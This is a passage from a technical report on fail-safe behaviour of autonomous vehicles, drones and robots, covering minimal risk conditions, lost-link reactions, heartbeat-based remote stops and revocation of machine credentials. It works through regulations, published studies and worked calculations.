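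This flexibility makes sense for a regulation that has to cover everything from small city vehicles to lorries. But it means a manufacturer has to justify its choice of stopping place in the safety case, and two approval authorities may judge the same argument differently. The text may become more specific, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The EU also has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from 24 March 2026.

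### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a car stopped in a lane with moving traffic has reached a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 allows such a stop, even when it breaks traffic rules. UN Regulation No. 157 also lists the car's own lane among the possible stopping areas. The widely used definition by SAE, the engineering association behind the automation levels, requires a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Karakaya reads this as including a standstill in the lane.

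Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objects to this reading in an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He proposes splitting the term in two. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the one that a fully working driving system should reach, given the state of the rest of the car and the road. The *attainable* one is the best that the actual system can manage, including its own faults and design limits. His three examples all end with a car in a live lane:

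| What happens | Expected condition | Attainable condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stopped on the shoulder | Stopped in the lane |

In the first two cases, no driving system could have done better. In the third, the car could still reach the shoulder, but its driving system could no longer tell whether the way was clear. Smith counts this as a failure of the system, though not necessarily a sign of bad design.

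He argues that without the distinction the definition becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can reach with its remaining abilities, every system that reliably stops always reaches it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would then qualify as level 4, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 would disappear. A manufacturer could also lower the standard it has to meet by leaving out a backup sensor.

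The main difficulty, which Smith acknowledges, is deciding which parts belong to the driving system and which to the rest of the car. If a brake actuator fails, for example, the answer may depend on whether a conventional car would have the same part. A robotaxi designed without a steering wheel may have no conventional version to compare it with.

There is still a good case for allowing in-lane stops as a last resort. A car that has lost its side and rear sensors would have to cross one or more lanes blind to reach the shoulder, and one that has lost its forward sensors becomes more dangerous the farther it drives. Many tunnels, bridges and city streets have no shoulder at all. A complete ban might also encourage developers to let damaged cars drive for too long, because a car would break the rule only by stopping in a lane.

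But the risk of an in-lane stop grows the longer the car stays there. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, a vehicle arrives every 3 seconds on average. If it takes 20 minutes to remove the stopped car, about 400 drivers have to brake or change lanes in time. In slow city traffic, most of them will manage easily, although the car may block an ambulance. On an unlit motorway, a single inattentive driver could cause a fatal crash. Stopping in the lane may therefore be the safest option when the failure occurs, even if the car cannot safely stay there.

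Under Smith's distinction, regulators can permit the stop and still record it as a failure when the driving system caused it. Regulation 185 doesn't require such a record. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April 2026, points out that manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place either. A fleet whose cars regularly stop in live lanes could therefore have nothing to report in this category.

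### What a drone does when it loses its link

When a drone has received no valid control signal for a set time, it treats the link as lost and starts a reaction that its operator or manufacturer has programmed in advance. There are four basic options:

- *Hold.* A multirotor hovers, and a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, flies in circles. This gives the link time to recover, and it works well for short interruptions. If the drone holds for too long, it no longer has enough energy for anything except landing where it is.
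- *Return.* The drone flies back to its take-off point or another stored location. It may hit a building or a crane on the way if it flies too low, or meet other aircraft if it climbs first. The stored point may also be wrong, for instance if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved.
- *Land.* The drone descends where it is. This is a good choice over an empty field but a dangerous one over a road, a crowd or water.
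- *End the flight.* The drone cuts its motors and falls, with a parachute if it has one. This makes sense only if continuing would be worse, for example if the drone is heading out of its permitted area towards an airport and no longer responds to its own flight controller.

Many drones combine these options, holding first, then returning, and landing early if the battery runs low. The maximum time for the hold is

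t_hold = t_battery − D / (v − w) − t_reserve

where t_battery is the remaining flight time, D the distance to the return point, v the drone's airspeed, w the headwind on the way back and t_reserve the time it needs for landing and as a margin. A drone 9 km away with 20 minutes of battery left, an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a reserve of 5 minutes can hold for 5 minutes in still air. Against a headwind of 5 metres per second, the return takes 15 minutes instead of 10, so the drone has to turn back immediately. A fixed holding time that was safe on a calm day can therefore strand the drone on a windy one.

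A falling drone also needs a lot of space. From a height of 120 metres, a drone without a parachute takes about 5 seconds to reach the ground. If it was flying at 15 metres per second, it could land up to 74 metres further on and hit the ground at up to 51 metres per second, though air resistance reduces both figures. A parachute makes the impact much softer but gives the wind more time to push the drone sideways. At a descent rate of 5 metres per second, a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it about 190 metres.

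The return and landing functions also depend on knowing the drone's position. Interference that blocks the control link may block satellite navigation too, making a return flight unreliable. Without satellite navigation, a multirotor can still hold its height and descend, but it drifts with the wind unless it has cameras or other sensors to measure its movement over the ground.

European law makes the manufacturer responsible for a drone's basic reaction to a lost link. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, drones in classes C1 to C3, which weigh up to 25 kg, need a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight with as little effect as possible on people on the ground and on other aircraft. The regulation leaves open how the flight ends, which can be by a controlled landing. Drones in classes C5 and C6, for certain higher-risk flights, must also let the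 pilot force them down independently of the automatic flight control. That command would not reach the drone if it were sent over the failed control link.

In the United States, drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) are covered by Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules. Part 107 makes the pilot responsible for ensuring that the drone poses no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft after a loss of control for any reason, but it doesn't prescribe a lost-link manoeuvre. This works as long as the pilot can see the drone and the area below it, as Part 107 normally requires. On longer flights the pilot can't judge whether the ground is clear, so the operator must choose safe routes and landing sites beforehand. In August 2025 the agency proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

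A larger unmanned aircraft may share airspace with airliners. Air traffic controllers then need to know in advance where it will hold, which route it will take and when it will leave the hold, so they can keep other traffic clear of it. If it has a transponder, it can transmit code 7400 to signal that its pilot has lost the link.

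## Remote stop commands and loss of connection

A supervisor's system can stop a robot remotely by sending a stop command, or by ceasing to send a regular "continue" signal, called a heartbeat, without which the robot stops itself. Only the heartbeat method works when the connection has failed, but it also stops the robot whenever the network fails for long enough.

### Stop on command and stop on silence

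A stop command works only if the robot receives it. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, sending the command three times cuts the chance of losing all three to one in a million. But repeating the command doesn't help if the robot has driven into an underground car park with no signal. The robot could acknowledge each command so that the supervisor would notice the failure, but the supervisor would still have no way to stop it. A delivery robot moving at 2.2 metres per second covers more than 130 metres in a one-minute outage.

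*TEAR* (2026), which tested the remote control of robots in simulation, warns that a robot may also keep following old commands when new ones are lost. In these tests, moderate message loss had little effect on whether the robot completed its task, but severe loss made it succeed less often. An operator may therefore get little warning before the link becomes unusable.

A robot that uses a heartbeat keeps moving only while it receives regular messages. Each valid message restarts a timer on the robot, and the robot stops if the timer runs out, whether the radio, the network or the supervisor's computer has failed. IEC 62745, the standard for wireless machine controls, calls this a passive stop, and calls a stop triggered by a command an active stop (IEC (2017)). A draft revision adds provisions on cybersecurity (IEC (2025)).

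A heartbeat confirms only that its sender and the path to the robot are working. If a server generates it automatically, it continues even when the supervisor's screen has frozen. The heartbeat therefore has to originate as close as possible to the person or function that the robot depends on. The timer has to run on a controller that keeps working if the robot's main computer crashes.

Most designs need both a stop command and a heartbeat timeout. When the link is working, a command takes effect as soon as it arrives, whereas a supervisor who only stopped the heartbeat would have to wait for the timer to run out. The heartbeat covers lost commands.

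### The worst-case time to standstill

Suppose the supervisor's system sends a heartbeat every h seconds and the robot stops after n misses in a row. In the worst case, the link breaks just after a heartbeat has arrived. The time until the robot stands still is then

T = n × h + t_p + v / b

where t_p is the time the robot needs to process the timeout, v its speed and b its braking deceleration. It travels

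d = v × (n × h + t_p) + v² / 2b.

With 10 heartbeats a second, a stop after 3 misses and a processing time of 0.1 seconds, a robot that brakes from 2.2 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared needs

0.3 + 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.5 seconds

and covers 2.1 metres. A supervisor who presses the stop button during the outage doesn't have to wait any longer than this, because the robot has already started counting. The limit does not include the time the supervisor needs to notice a danger while the link is working.

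The formula also assumes that heartbeats arrive promptly. If the network delays one by 2 seconds and the robot accepts it as new, the timer restarts on information that is already 2 seconds old. The robot therefore has to check the age of each message and reject any that is older than a set limit, called the validity window. The designer has to add this window to T. With a window of 0.1 seconds, the worst case in the example rises to 1.6 seconds.

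### A safety-rated stop over an untrusted network

Factories have long sent safety signals over networks that are not certified for safety. The international standard IEC 61784-3 sets out how to do this using a "black channel", in which the sender and receiver treat everything between them as unreliable and check each message themselves. According to *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022), the network then needs no safety validation of its own, which is particularly useful for radio links because their quality changes constantly.

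The network can repeat, lose, insert, reorder, corrupt, delay or misdirect a message, or deliver one that only appears to come from the right sender. The two ends detect these errors with a few simple measures:

- A *sequence number* rises by one with each message, so the receiver notices if a message is missing, repeated or out of order.
- A *timeout* triggers the stop if no valid message arrives in time.
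- A *checksum*, which the sender calculates from the content, no longer matches if interference has changed the message.
- An *address* shows which robot the message is for.
- An *authentication code*, which the sender calculates with a secret key, prevents outsiders from composing valid messages.

*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable stop button. Each message from the button carries up to 18 bytes of safety data, one byte for the address, one that contains the counter, four for the checksum and four for the authentication code. A 4-byte checksum lets a randomly garbled message pass about once in 4.3 billion times. Anyone who deliberately changes a message can recalculate the checksum, so the message also needs the authentication code.

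Almost any network fault now produces an invalid message or a missing one. The receiver discards invalid messages, so either one causes a timeout if it persists. A network fault can still stop the robot needlessly, but apart from a very small remaining error rate, it can't keep the robot moving when it should stop.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a stop of this kind, built at Siemens for a small humanoid that carries cubes between two workstations. When someone steps through a light curtain, a safety controller sends a stop message over an industrial wireless network, and the robot comes to a balanced standstill with its motors still on. If valid messages stop arriving, the robot does the same after at most 192 milliseconds, the limit set for its timeout.

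The researchers interrupted the link in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and halted the safety controller. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. But 12 successful trials are too few to establish how reliable the stop is, because they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

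The paper's worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds is also slightly too low for a broken link, because it includes only 39 milliseconds for the radio message. If the link fails just as someone steps through the light curtain, the robot has to wait the full 192 milliseconds, which brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another quarter of a metre in the extra time.

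A bigger problem is that the robot receives the stop message on an ordinary onboard computer with no safety rating, which passes it to the manufacturer's balancing software. The black channel removes the need to certify the network, but both ends of the link still have to be reliable. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete stop meets any safety level.

### Delays over Wi-Fi, private 5G and satellite

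The designer has to set the timeout according to the longest delays, since these trigger the stop. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, compared three connections between a wireless gateway and a machine controller, sending 10,000 messages for each configuration. They ran the test in an ordinary office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby. With the safety checks and the strongest encryption they tested, the delays were as follows:

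| Connection | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

Wi-Fi was more than five times as fast as 5G on average, but its worst delay was longer. With a timeout of 70 milliseconds, the machine would have stopped at least once over Wi-Fi in every configuration and never over 5G. The paper concludes that private 5G may be the better choice for safety functions because its delays are bounded. The data only partly support this, because 10,000 messages at one every 50 milliseconds take just over eight minutes, so the test could easily miss a delay that occurs once a day. The researchers also have not yet tested the system with many devices or heavy traffic.

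Much of the 5G delay came from the safety protocol. It uses a request and a reply, which lets the receiver measure the reply's age with its own clock but requires two trips across the network. This raised the average delay from 15 to 27 milliseconds. Encryption added less than 4 milliseconds more. Its main drawback was that it lengthened messages on the separate radio link to the sensors. On that link, adding the safety data cut the number of devices that could share a channel from eight to four, and adding the authentication code cut it to two.

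In an earlier test, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024, *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*) measured the delay from an emergency-stop button through a controller and back to the machine, over private 5G and a short-range radio link. The delay averaged 66.8 milliseconds and reached a maximum of 113.5. Adding up the longest delay of each segment gave 149.6 milliseconds, from which they calculated a safety distance of 0.3 metres for a hand moving at 2 metres per second. This distance leaves out the machine's own stopping time, and would grow to 1.3 metres if the machine took another 0.5 seconds to stop. The equipment stood still, about 7 metres from the antenna and in direct view of it, so delays may well be longer for a moving robot.

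Wired systems have traditionally used much shorter timeouts. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical values below 30 milliseconds for portable control panels, with a message sent every 4 to 8 milliseconds. The private 5G network in the 2026 test would have exceeded a 30-millisecond timeout on about half its messages.

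There is less evidence on satellite links. In *The Starlink Robot*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe the links' performance during movement and behind obstacles as poorly understood. They fitted a mobile robot with a Starlink terminal to collect data. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) measures delay from a moving vehicle every 10 milliseconds and records when each outage begins and how long it lasts. Outage length is likely to matter more than the usual delay. If a bridge blocks the sky for 10 metres, a robot moving at 2.2 metres per second loses the link for about 4.5 seconds, however fast the connection is otherwise.

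### How often a robot stops needlessly

If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability p, it loses n particular heartbeats in a row with probability pⁿ. The average time until the robot stops needlessly is approximately

h / (pⁿ × (1 − p)).

With 10 heartbeats a second, 1% loss and a stop after 3 misses, this is

0.1 / (0.000001 × 0.99) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

That may be acceptable for one robot, but in a fleet of 1,000 that run continuously, it means about 36 needless stops an hour. If a supervisor needs two minutes to check and restart each robot, these stops alone would keep more than one person busy around the clock.

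Waiting for five misses makes needless stops 10,000 times rarer. A single robot would then make one about every 32 years, and the fleet about every 12 days. Waiting also adds 0.2 seconds of delay, in which the robot travels another 44 centimetres.

By the same calculation, faster heartbeats would solve the problem without making the robot less safe. At 30 heartbeats a second, the robot could tolerate 9 misses within the original 0.3 seconds and would stop needlessly about once in a billion years. No real radio link is that reliable, and the figure is unrealistic because the calculation treats losses as independent.

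### Why bursts of loss break the calculation

Radio losses tend to come in bursts because, as *xHAP* (2025) explains, the conditions that cause one loss can persist over several transmissions. For example, a lorry parked between the robot and the antenna blocks every heartbeat until the robot has moved past it. Sending heartbeats more often during that time only increases the number lost.

Lost heartbeats cause far more needless stops when the losses come in bursts. In a simple model, the network loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss, the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. The average burst is then only two heartbeats long. Half of all bursts reach a second loss and half of those reach a third, so a quarter of bursts stop a robot that is set to stop after three misses in a row. At 10 heartbeats a second, a burst begins every 20 seconds on average, so the robot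 stops needlessly every 80 seconds on average, compared with every 28 hours if losses were independent. Waiting for five misses instead of three reduces the number of stops by a factor of 4, compared with 10,000 if losses were independent.

*Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if two links have the same loss rate and the same average burst length, their risks of a long interruption can be very different. For example, if every burst of lost heartbeats were two heartbeats long, a robot that stops after three misses would never stop needlessly. If nine out of ten bursts were one heartbeat long and the tenth were eleven, the average would still be two. But even a robot that waited for ten misses would then stop every 200 seconds.

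Designers therefore need to measure how long outages last on the routes where the robots will work. One common cause is the switch from one radio cell to the next. Beuster and colleagues found that their portable stop button took about half a second to reconnect when the signal was strong. With the weakest signal they tried, it took 2.9 seconds on average and up to 5.9 seconds. A robot with the same radio and a timeout of 0.3 seconds would stop at every cell boundary.

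A longer timeout would prevent these stops but would also apply everywhere else. The paper suggests fitting two radios, so that one can connect to the new cell before the other leaves the old one, or switching cells only at safe places. A second radio also helps with other outages, provided it doesn't share a weak point with the first. For example, if both networks depend on the same supervision server, both connections will drop when that server fails.

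### Slowing down before stopping

A robot can slow down after a short silence and stop only if the silence continues. The following table compares four designs for the delivery robot, using the same processing time and braking as before and the model in which half of all losses are followed by another. In the last row, the robot slows to half its speed after 3 misses.

| Reaction | Distance after the link breaks | Needless stops |
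|---|---|---|
| Stop after 3 misses | 2.1 m | Every 80 seconds |
| Stop after 5 misses | 2.5 m | Every 5 minutes |
| Stop after 10 misses | 3.6 m | Every 2.8 hours |
| Slow after 3 misses, stop after 10 | 2.3 m | Every 2.8 hours |

If the robot slows down before stopping, needless stops are as rare as when it waits for ten misses, but it travels only about 20 centimetres further than if it had stopped after three. This works because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The robot slows down about 45 times an hour, but usually for less than a second.

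A later stage can let the robot finish what it is doing. If it loses the link with 5 metres of a road still to cross, it can reach the pavement in 2.3 seconds at full speed, while stopping would leave it in front of traffic. A sensible sequence would be to slow down, start nothing new, finish any crossing already begun, and then stop at the edge of the pavement. If the robot is already crossing, it may have to skip slowing down, since that would keep it on the road for longer.

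This requires the robot to operate without its supervisor for a few seconds. *TEAR* recommends that remotely controlled robots keep a control program on board for when the connection is poor. A robot without one can only brake, so its operator should probably keep it away from places where it can't stop safely.

A serious objection to finishing the manoeuvre is that the supervisor may have been trying to stop the robot because of a danger that its own sensors missed. The robot can't distinguish this case from any other loss of connection. Most losses are probably caused by ordinary network faults, so continuing for a few seconds will usually be safer on a busy road. On an empty pavement, continuing has little benefit, so the robot may as well stop early. In either case, a stop command that does arrive should override the sequence, and the sequence needs a fixed time limit. The same limit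 can enforce a revocation if the heartbeat also carries the robot's permission to operate.

Reactions can also depend on the kind of fault. *Jiao* (2026) describes a safety layer for messages between parts of a robot's computer. It drops a single corrupted message and tries again, but repeated corruption leads to a safe stop. One late message puts the robot into a restricted mode, and persistent delays stop it. Repeated or reordered messages restrict the robot but don't stop it. If messages stop arriving, a separate safety unit takes over the outputs. These distinctions make sense because a single garbled message is probably caused by interference, while a late one suggests that the robot is acting on old information. But the paper's experiments concern the timing of the control loop, so they don't show whether the graded reactions reduce accidents or needless stops.

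### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires remotely controlled mobile machines to stop if the control signal is lost. It applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* and a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirm that a 2026 amendment on artificial intelligence did not change this date. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before then.

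The regulation covers machinery in general, which would include most warehouse and delivery robots. It excludes cars under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, and aircraft where aviation law already covers the same requirements.

For any machine, a failure of wireless control or the loss or return of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns, and a lost connection must not prevent it from completing a stop that someone has already ordered. The rule for the humanoid at Siemens is stricter, because a person has to confirm every restart.

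The regulation distinguishes between remotely controlled and autonomous machines. A remotely controlled mobile machine must stop "automatically and immediately" if it receives a stop signal, if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it detects no validation signal (in effect, a heartbeat) within a specified time. The regulation does not set this time, so the manufacturer has to choose it and justify the choice in the risk assessment. The machine must respond only to signals from the control units intended for it, which is one reason each message needs an address and some form of authentication.

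An autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders remotely. Where it needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

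This last rule is hard to apply to short outages. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, and a robot that loses its connection for half a second probably doesn't have to stop. But the text doesn't specify how long the connection may be down before the function counts as inactive. It is also unclear what a robot should do if it loses its link on a crossing. In autonomous mode, it can arguably continue to the pavement, since reaching a safe position is part of a safe stop. Under remote control, it would have to stop immediately once the specified time had passed, even in the middle of the road. A manufacturer could try to avoid this by having the robot switch to autonomous mode before the time runs out, but only if its sensors and software allow it to finish crossing safely without the driver.

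## How a system decides that a machine should lose its credential

Stopping a robot leaves its credential valid, so the revocation authority has to decide separately whether the robot should keep it. The evidence may come from the robot's own software, from other machines that have detected it sending false information, or from records, such as one showing that its insurance has expired.

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) describes current standards for communication between vehicles as vague about how to handle revocation. An authority therefore has to choose how much evidence it needs before revoking a credential. If it requires little, it catches more faulty machines but also revokes the credentials of more machines that work properly.

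### Checking the machine's software

Attestation uses protected hardware to provide evidence of which software a device is running. As the device loads its programs, it computes a digest of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps a record of these digests that software can add to but can't rewrite. The chip signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. A program called the verifier checks the signature and compares the digests with those of approved software.

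A digest that is missing from the list shows that a file has changed, but not why. An attacker may have replaced the file, or the maintenance team may have installed an update before adding it to the list. Attestation also can't detect a dirty camera or a mistake in approved software. It describes the device only as it was when it was measured, so the evidence ages until the next measurement.

### Stale evidence and late decisions

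*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this ageing matters when a vehicle can't wait. In its scenario, an emergency vehicle approaching a junction requests a green light from a roadside computer. The roadside computer first checks that the vehicle is registered. It then checks with a verifier that the roadside computer's own software is intact, because a computer that has been tampered with could give any answer. The verifier renews its evidence every 2 seconds, so the evidence may be up to 2 seconds old when the request arrives.

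A vehicle at distance d and speed v leaves the roadside computer a time budget of D = d / v. Two margins then determine whether the decision is still useful:

M_R = D − (t_d − t_r)

M_F = F_max − (t_d − t_a)

Here t_r is the time of the request, t_d the time of the decision and t_a the time of the attestation. The response margin M_R is the time left when the decision arrives. The freshness margin M_F is how far the evidence is from F_max, the greatest age that the operator accepts. The system checks the conditions in a fixed order, which gives four outcomes:

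1. *Integrity failure:* the software or the vehicle's registration does not pass the check.
2. *Stale:* the check passes, but M_F is negative.
3. *Late:* the evidence is fresh enough, but M_R is negative.
4. *Permit:* the check passes and neither margin is negative.

For example, a vehicle 50 metres away at 110 km/h leaves a budget of 1.64 seconds. Nikou and colleagues set F_max equal to this budget. If the evidence is 1 second old at the request and the decision takes 0.42 seconds, the median in their tests, the margins are

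M_R = 1.64 − 0.42 = 1.22 seconds

M_F = 1.64 − 1.42 = 0.22 seconds

and the vehicle gets its green light. If the evidence is 1.5 seconds old, M_F falls to −0.28 seconds and the system refuses, although the decision comes more than a second before the vehicle does. With requests at random moments in the 2-second cycle, the system would refuse about 39% of them at this speed and distance.

A driving simulator supplied the vehicle's position and speed, the roadside computer had a real TPM, and a small circuit board stood in for the vehicle's radio unit. The researchers timed 50 requests, which took 0.42 seconds on average and 0.62 seconds at most. They applied these times to 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, and counted a combination as usable if at least 95% of the measured times satisfied both margins. Forty-six of the 60 were usable. A simulation that assumed instant decisions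 and fresh evidence would have accepted all 60.

All 14 refusals were for stale evidence, but this follows partly from the choice of F_max. When the system decides, any evidence that predates the request is older than the time the decision took. If F_max is no larger than D, every late decision therefore also has stale evidence, and the system reports it as stale. None of the 50 measured decisions was late. The slowest took 0.62 seconds, and the tightest budget, for 20 metres at 110 km/h, was 0.65 seconds. When the researchers flooded the network with traffic, the slowest of seven decisions took 0.66 seconds and would have missed that budget. An attacker who can't forge evidence might therefore still block a request by slowing the network.

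Renewing the evidence more often helps considerably. With a renewal every 0.5 seconds, 54 combinations were usable, compared with 24 at 10 seconds, the longest gap the verifier tolerates. The operator can also have the vehicle send its request from further away. The minimum distance is

d_min = v × (Q + A)

where Q is the decision time that 95% of requests stay within, 0.56 seconds here, and A is the age of the evidence at the request. At 110 km/h, this gives 17 metres with perfectly fresh evidence, 78 metres if it is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old.

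These figures apply to one simulated junction and an ordinary data network instead of a vehicle radio. They are also optimistic, because real traffic lights need time to clear the crossing traffic. The researchers ran the permit and integrity cases on the hardware but only calculated the stale ones. More seriously, the verifier runs on the same roadside computer that it checks, so an attacker who controls that computer could ignore a bad result. The vehicle has no security chip in this setup, and an attacker could fake the hardware address and software digest it sends.

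The most useful part of the study for revocation is its separation of the four outcomes. Only an integrity failure is evidence against a machine. A stale result calls for a new measurement, and a late result calls for a faster network or an earlier request. An authority that only counted refusals could revoke machines because they work in places with slow connections. An integrity failure can mean either an unregistered vehicle or a roadside computer with altered files, so the authority has to determine which of the two should lose its credential.

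### Missed updates, recalls and lapsed insurance

An operator's records may show that a robot has missed a security update, that its maker has recalled its brakes, or that its insurance has expired. The authority checks these records by comparing a version number, a serial number or a date, so the result is rarely ambiguous. It can still be wrong, for example if the insurer has received a payment but not yet updated its database.

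Attestation can settle some of these cases. It shows which software version the robot is running, whereas the operator's records may show only that a server sent the update. Attestation can't show whether a mechanic has replaced the brakes.

Most compliance problems are foreseeable and easy to fix, so suspension usually fits them better than revocation. The authority can announce a deadline in advance and lift the suspension once the record is in order. A recall for brakes that may fail is more urgent, and the operator has to stop the robots as well as suspend their credentials. With insurance, a single clerical error could suspend a whole fleet, because one policy may cover every robot in it.

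### Known machines and anonymous messages

A recall notice lists serial numbers, which the authority can use to identify the affected machines and withdraw their credentials. A false message, however, may not reveal who sent it. Connected vehicles typically sign their broadcasts under pseudonyms, short-lived certificates that don't name the vehicle, so that nobody can track it from place to place. Another vehicle that notices a false message can therefore report only the sender's pseudonym.

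One option is to trace the pseudonym back to the vehicle and then revoke by identity. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *CATS*. The central authority in their system links every report to a real vehicle, and they acknowledge that a breach of this authority would endanger drivers' privacy.

The authority can instead revoke a credential based on the message alone. *Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* describes a scheme in which the authority can exclude a misbehaving vehicle without learning its long-term identity. A protected component in each vehicle creates the pseudonyms, so no outside body needs to keep a list of which vehicle each one belongs to.

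Message-based revocation protects privacy but makes it harder to combine evidence against a vehicle. If a vehicle changes its pseudonym every five minutes and sends one false message under each, an authority that can't link the pseudonyms sees what look like twelve vehicles an hour, each with one complaint. It has to act on single reports or miss the pattern. Identity-based revocation is probably simpler for a company's delivery robots, which have no driver to track, but message-based revocation makes more sense for private cars.

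### Reports from other vehicles

A valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. A registered car with a broken sensor can announce an obstacle that doesn't exist, and its message will pass every cryptographic check. Other vehicles can notice the error if they can see the same spot.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, proposes a rule for turning such observations into a revocation. It targets vehicles that build up a good reputation with correct reports about potholes and then lie about crashes. Each vehicle that witnesses an event compares the reports it has received with what its own sensors show. It keeps a trust score L between 0 and 1 for every sender, starting at 0.5, and updates it as follows:

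- after a correct report, L rises to L + α × (1 − L);
- after a false report, L falls to (1 − β) × L.

Both α and β increase with the severity of the event and the importance of its location. For the most serious events, α is 0.135 and β is 0.668 if both vehicles had a clear view. For trivial events, α is only 0.03. One false report about a serious crash therefore lowers a vehicle's score from 0.8 to 0.27, and the vehicle then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to return to 0.8.

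Every 50 seconds, a central authority combines the scores from all witnesses. It gives less weight to witnesses that have low scores themselves and to those whose ratings regularly differ from the median, since they may be lying about others. The authority revokes a vehicle's credential when its combined score is below 0.39 for three rounds in a row. At least 100 seconds pass between the first of these rounds and the third, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 km in that time.

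Abasıkeleş-Turgut also tested shorter and longer waits. In the following simulations, about a quarter of the 150 vehicles hid serious hazards and gave false ratings. The delay runs from an attacker's first opportunity to lie until its revocation.

| Bad rounds required | Attackers revoked | Honest vehicles revoked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 137 s |
| 3 | 89.5% | 7.8% | 251 s |
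| 5 | 69.8% | 2.4% | 368 s |

With roughly 112 honest vehicles, waiting for three rounds instead of one reduces wrongful revocations from about 24 to 9. A short run of bad ratings, such as when an honest vehicle has misjudged a distant event, often ends before the third round. However, waiting also gives an attacker almost two more minutes to keep lying and lets a few attackers escape revocation altogether.

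IPEK wrongly revoked the credentials of 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles across eight kinds of attack, with attackers making up as much as 25% of all vehicles. The beta reputation system, a standard method that adds up good and bad ratings, wrongly revoked 7.8% to 49.7%, though it was usually faster. IPEK still worked well with 40% attackers if they lied about events but rated other vehicles honestly, but it broke down at about one third attackers if they also gave false ratings. Attackers then formed the majority of witnesses for some vehicles, so the system treated honest ratings as suspicious. In the worst tests, with 40% attackers, it revoked practically every honest vehicle and only about 5% of the attackers.

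Real results would probably be worse, because the simulated network was ideal. Every message reached all vehicles within 500 metres, and the single roadside station had unlimited range. Lost messages would leave the authority with fewer ratings and might delay a revocation. The simulation also covered only 1,000 seconds in one artificial street grid, and it left out attackers who invent events. IPEK assumes that each vehicle keeps one identity, so it would need a way to link each vehicle's pseudonyms.

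Receivers have to protect themselves while the authority is still collecting evidence. A connected vehicle typically broadcasts its position and speed ten times a second, so it can send 1,000 messages during IPEK's minimum wait. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) proposes, but has not yet tested, software that decides within 10 milliseconds whether to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or pass it to a roadside computer for further checking, all without a revocation. A vehicle that drops a genuine emergency-braking alert may cause the crash the alert was meant to prevent, so Medam's design passes on doubtful messages instead of dropping them.

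### Why most of the accused may be honest

The share of wrongful accusations depends heavily on how many machines misbehave in the first place. If p is the share of misbehaving machines, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of honest machines that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged machine is really misbehaving is

P = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

In one of its better tests, IPEK caught 94.8% of attackers and wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest vehicles. A quarter of the vehicles were attackers, so 97% of the flags were correct.

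Suppose a city has 10,000 connected vehicles and only 10 of them misbehave. With the same error rates, the detector catches 9 or 10 of these but also flags 0.9% of the other 9,990, or about 90 honest vehicles. About nine out of ten flags are false. At these rates, most flagged vehicles are honest whenever fewer than about 1 in 100 vehicles misbehave.

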